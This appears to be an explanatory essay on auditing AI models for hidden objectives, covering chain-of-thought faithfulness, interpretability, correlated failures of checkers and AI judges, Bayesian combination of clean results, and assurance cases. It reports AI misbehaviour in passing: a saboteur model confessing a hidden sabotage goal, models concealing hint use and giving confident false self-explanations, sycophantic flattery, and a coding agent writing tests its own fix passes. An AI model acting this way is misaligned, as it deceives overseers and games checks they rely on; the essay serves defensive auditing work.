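This method is useful for anyone with more transcripts than they can read. The result is only moderately reassuring, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. While working out what to do, one saboteur wrote that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

### What a model writes before it answers

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this text without any special tool, and it sometimes contains a confession like the saboteur's. But she observes only the words. She has to infer whether they describe what produced the answer, and she can test that inference.

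Suppose she asks a multiple-choice question and the model answers C. She asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model now answers B. If this happens reliably, the professor's opinion changed the answer. If the written reasoning discusses only the merits of B, it leaves out the real cause. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often don't reveal that they used a hint. Karvonen and colleagues found similar omissions in ordinary conversations without planted hints.

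A model's written reasoning is much stronger evidence when it mentions sabotage than when it doesn't. Neel Nanda, a researcher who did much to popularise interpretability, expects the text to be most informative when a task is near the limit of the model's ability, because the model then probably has to write down its intermediate steps to get the task right. Auditors should therefore give the model difficult tasks. They should also ask whether the company has ever trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, because such training could stop the model from mentioning sabotage without stopping the sabotage itself.

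She could also ask the model afterwards why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach by training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at it, but a different model trained on the same examples could predict a model's behaviour just as well as that model could itself. The models therefore seemed to have learned about themselves as an outsider would. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in full, the models often gave specific, confident explanations that were wrong.

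### Whether the box has to be opened

People who favour interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, often argue that a deceptive AI could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal numbers. Nanda once accepted this argument. In 2025 he wrote that people who make it apply a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors, and a tool that finds no deception may have missed it. He doubts that either approach will make people highly confident that a very advanced AI is safe, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is not certain, partly because future AI systems might do an enormous amount of interpretability research.

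He still wants people to use interpretability alongside other methods, since it may catch things that they miss.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He also argues that studying the insides of networks has already helped people improve them. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for visualising an image classifier to build a better one.

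Full access to a system, however, is not always enough to understand it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. They could record everything in it and switch off any part, but the methods did not reveal how it worked.

Potts also concedes that he has no safety success story to offer. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability tools to find the cause or correct it. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for the longer term. Nanda would probably give an auditor much the same advice, though he expects less of interpretability.

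*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that understanding a system's insides is the wrong condition for allowing its use. Nobody asks for a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals look at her training and examinations, limit her to certain operations, follow her results, and can withdraw her permission. The paper proposes that each use of an AI system should likewise meet six conditions:

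- It stays within a stated field of use.
- Independent people can check it.
- Somebody monitors it after release.
- A named person or organisation is responsible for it.
- People it affects can appeal.
- Somebody can withdraw permission, under rules set in advance.

Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so excellent monitoring can't make up for the lack of an appeal. Many existing systems would fail. In a review cited by the paper, only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included plans for a forward-looking study after release.

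The conditions must be met for each use, because an AI system that is good at one task may be bad at a similar one. In an experiment with consultants, AI improved their work on many tasks. But on one complex management problem that the AI handled badly, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

This is sensible advice for a client who wants to translate leases. If a bilingual lawyer checks every clause, she doesn't need to know how the model chose the words. The comparison with surgeons works less well for hidden objectives. A surgeon operates on one patient at a time, so a hospital can stop her after a few bad results, but copies of one model may serve millions of people at once. Being able to withdraw permission after harm occurs is also little protection against a model that behaves well until it can do something irreversible.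 The paper accepts that internal evidence can reveal things about a model's objectives that other evidence can't, so an auditor checking for hidden objectives still has a reason to look inside.

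## Combining checks into a verdict

Suppose the auditor runs two tools that look for hidden objectives in the contract model, and neither finds one. Her client wants a single statement of how likely the model is to have a hidden objective, and of the conditions that estimate depends on. How much the second clean result adds depends largely on whether the two tools tend to miss the same things.

### Two checks that miss the same faults

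If each of two checks misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, both miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, r, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. When each check misses a share p of faults, the share that both miss is

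p² + r·p(1 − p)

Engineers call it correlated failure when two checks fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. If each check misses 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of faults. The second check then lets through more than half of what the first one missed, and testing each check alone would not reveal this.

Two checks can fail together even if they share no parts and their makers have never met. If 15 faults in every 100 are hard to find, and each check misses 60% of those and about 1% of the rest, then each check misses about ten faults, nine hard and one easy. Even if the checks are independent on any given fault, both will miss 36% of the 15 hard ones, or about 5.4 faults, which is almost the same number as a correlation of 0.5 between their misses would produce.

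### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

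Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

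Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323, although by chance the two would probably have had no failures in common.

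Some programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and these programmers had forgotten one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as in the example of the 15 hard faults.

They had tried only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

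Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 1.

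Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that a majority vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. A vote corrects a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but it gives the wrong answer when two make the same mistake.

The auditor can measure the correlation between her own tools' misses if she has models whose flaws she already knows. Suppose two tools each miss 58 of 100 planted flaws. They should have about 34 misses in common if the misses are independent, and about 46 if the correlation is 0.5.

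This kind of measurement becomes impossible when failures are extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be this reliable.

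Correlation measured on ordinary cases can also understate how often two checks will fail together if somebody is searching for a case that defeats both. The false Collatz proof passed two separately written checkers because it exploited a different fault in each.

### AI models that check each other

An auditor who can't read thousands of transcripts will often ask an AI model to judge them, and may ask a second model to confirm the result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time.

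Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An auditor who picks the two best models as her judges may therefore get two that make unusually similar errors.

These shared mistakes distort scores when one model marks another. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and on none of the other 20. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models less accurate than the judge. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge marked them wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly.

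Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of AI judges that had to choose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five fairly small models with two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

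Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones made the panel's errors more independent, but the three leading models alone gave the most accurate majority vote on one of the two datasets.

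A low average correlation can be misleading too. Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which a biased group of judges would lead the majority to the wrong answer. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The auditor should therefore check which cases her judges get wrong together, as well as their average correlation.

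Using a different type of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and decision models, another kind of AI judge, make correlated errors. The judges may all have read the marking instructions too literally or learned similar habits in training, but the data could not separate these explanations.

None of these experiments tested whether AI judges miss the same hidden objectives. They give the auditor good reason to doubt that two AI judges are independent, but she can't learn from them what the correlation is for her own task.

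### Agreement between sources of unknown quality

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know whether a tool works. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that such an instrument either always reports the truth or is a randomiser, whose reports don't depend on the truth.

Suppose she gives a new tool a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser would flag 10% of models whatever they contained. She starts with a 10% chance that the model has a hidden objective, and the tool flags it. The chance of a flag is

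- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if there is a hidden objective
- 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if there is not

The flag therefore multiplies the odds by 3.5 and raises the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 28%. For more evidence, she can run the same tool again or try another new tool of the same quality. If the other tool also flags the model, the odds rise by another factor of 3.5, and the chance becomes 58%. But if the first tool flags the model twice, the chances of the two flags are

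- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208 if there is a hidden objective
- 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 if there is not

These two flags multiply the original odds by 26, which gives 74%. Repeating the same test is better here than using an independent one, contrary to the usual advice. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) pointed out this possibility. A randomiser that flags one model in ten would rarely flag the same model twice, so the second flag is good evidence that the tool is reliable, which makes the first flag more convincing too. With two tools, she has to learn how reliable each one is separately.

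This result depends on how an unreliable tool behaves. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes compare several possibilities, including a model by Claveau in which an unreliable source always gives the same answer. Suppose one in ten faulty tools flags everything and the rest flag nothing. The first flag again raises the chance to 28%. A second flag from the same tool doesn't change it, because a tool that flags everything would flag it again anyway. A flag from another tool raises the chance to 58%.

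If an auditor runs the same software twice on the same file with the same settings, it will usually repeat its mistakes, so it is more like Claveau's faulty source than a randomiser. The usual advice to use different tools is therefore probably right for her. If she has only one tool, she can at least run it again from a different random starting point.

Agreement between sources is not evidence for a claim if the sources have no individual credibility. Roche takes this result from recent work on probability in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. If the auditor knows that all her tools give random results, a flag is equally likely whether or not there is a hidden objective, so after twenty flags in a row she should still put the probability of a hidden objective at 10%.

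### One audit worked through

The auditor can now calculate what her two clean results are worth. She needs five numbers, and it is important to record where each one comes from:

| Input | Value | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a hidden objective before testing | 10% | An assumption; nobody has counted how many such models have one |
| Share of hidden objectives that each tool detects | 42% | Pooled runs of Anthropic's auditing agent against one planted goal |
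| A more pessimistic detection rate | 13% | The same agent's single runs, used as a guess at how a tool might do on an objective that nobody planted |
| False alarms on models without one | 5% | An assumption, which she could test on clean models |
| Correlation between the tools | 0 or 0.5 | An assumption; the leading AI judges had 0.56, but on a different task |

If the model has a hidden objective, a tool that detects 42% of them gives a clean result 58% of the time. If the model has none, the tool gives a clean result 95% of the time. After one clean result, the chance of a hidden objective is

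(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.4%

For two clean results, she replaces 0.58 and 0.95 with the chances that both tools give clean results. If the tools are independent, these chances are 0.58² and 0.95². At a correlation of 0.5, the formula for shared misses gives 0.458 for a model with a hidden objective and 0.926 for a model without one.

| Result | Tools detect 42% | Tools detect 13% |
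| --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing | 10% | 10% |
| One clean result | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Two clean results, independent | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Two clean results, correlation 0.5 | 5.2% | 8.9% |

The detection rate matters more here than the correlation. With the pessimistic rate, even two independent clean results are weaker evidence than one clean result with the better rate. If the auditor has time for only one improvement, she should probably find out how well her tools detect objectives like the one she fears.

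The result also depends on the starting figure. If she had started at 30% instead of 10%, two clean results from the better tools at a correlation of 0.5 would have left her at about 17%. A client who disagrees with her 10% can redo the calculation with another figure only if she has reported hers.

A flag would have changed her estimate much more than a clean result did. One flag from the better tool would have raised the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 48%, because the tool flags 42% of models that have one and only 5% of those that don't. She could then have tried to demonstrate the objective directly.

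At the better detection rate, she would need five independent clean results to bring the chance of a hidden objective below 1%. She is unlikely to have five independent tools, and more tools can't help with objectives that all of them miss. Suppose three hidden objectives in ten are of a kind no existing tool can detect. Even if her tools caught all the others and never raised a false alarm, the chance of a hidden objective after a clean result would be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.9), or about 3.2%.

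### The argument behind the verdict

Engineers often present a conclusion like this as an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim that a system is safe. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reader can inspect. If the auditor wanted to claim that the model her client uses probably has no hidden objective, her case might have three parts:

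1. The file she tested is the one that customers use. Two engineers separately calculated the file's hash on the company's servers while she watched.
2. If the file had a hidden objective, at least one of her tools would probably have found it. Her evidence for this is the detection rates.
3. Neither tool found anything. Her logs show this.

The argument is weakest at the second step. At a correlation of 0.5, the two tools together would miss 46% of hidden objectives if each detects 42%, and 81% if each detects 13%. The step barely holds at a 46% miss rate and fails at 81%. The client should know that the estimate of about 5% comes mostly from her initial assumption that hidden objectives are rare.

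The auditor therefore has to claim less. Eigner and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which words each kind of evidence supports. In their system, "proved" requires a general proof or an exact certificate, and a test of individual cases supports only "checked on examples". When a claim receives several verdicts, the worst one stands. A good rule for the auditor would be to write "two searches found no hidden objective" and never "the model has no hidden objective".

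Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the view that nobody will fully understand complex software, and lists six conditions for acting responsibly anyway. People should state the scope and assumptions, provide evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible, show what remains unknown, make the result usable and keep it up to date. The list was written for software security, but it suits an audit well. The auditor's verdict might look like this:

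| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim examined | The weights file with the recorded hash has no hidden objective |
| Finding | Not established. Two searches found none. The estimated chance of one fell from 10% to between 4% and 9% |
| Evidence | Logs, settings and software versions for both searches, and for any search that she started and abandoned |
| Assumptions | The five inputs, with the source of each |
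| Trusted base | The software that ran the model, the recording of internal numbers that both tools read, the tools themselves, the published detection rates, and the servers' hash calculation |
| Not examined | Contracts in languages other than English, and instructions that the company adds to customers' prompts |
| Use it supports | Drafts that a lawyer reads before anyone signs them |
| What would overturn it | A flag that someone can reproduce, a fault in either tool, a lower detection rate on realistic flaws, or a change to the weights |
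| Responsibility and date | The lead auditor's name, the date of the last test and the date of the next review |

Both tools read the same recording, so a fault in the recording could have spoiled both results. Similarly, a second compiler is a poor check on the first if the first was used to build it.

### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

The main weakness of assurance cases is that their authors usually know which conclusion they want. In 2006, a year after engineers finished an assurance case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the assurance case largely as paperwork.

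Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with the 27 programs, has since argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe. Defenders of assurance cases can fairly answer that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack, but this helps only if somebody has the time and access to attack it.

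The danger grows when the party that wants the conclusion also produces the evidence. Dykstra gives the example of an AI coding agent that repairs a program and then writes the tests that its own repair passes. An AI company that chooses which audit results to publish has a similar advantage. Suppose it runs ten independent tools on a model that has a hidden objective, and each tool detects 42% of such objectives. There is a 99.7% chance that at least two tools will miss it, giving the company two clean results to publish.

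To prevent this, the auditor can give her client a list of the checks before she runs any, stating which result of each would count against the model. She then reports on every check, including those that failed to run. The client can also give the finished file to a second auditor and pay her to argue that the model *does* have a hidden objective. If the second auditor can make nearly as good a case from the same evidence, the first verdict was too confident.
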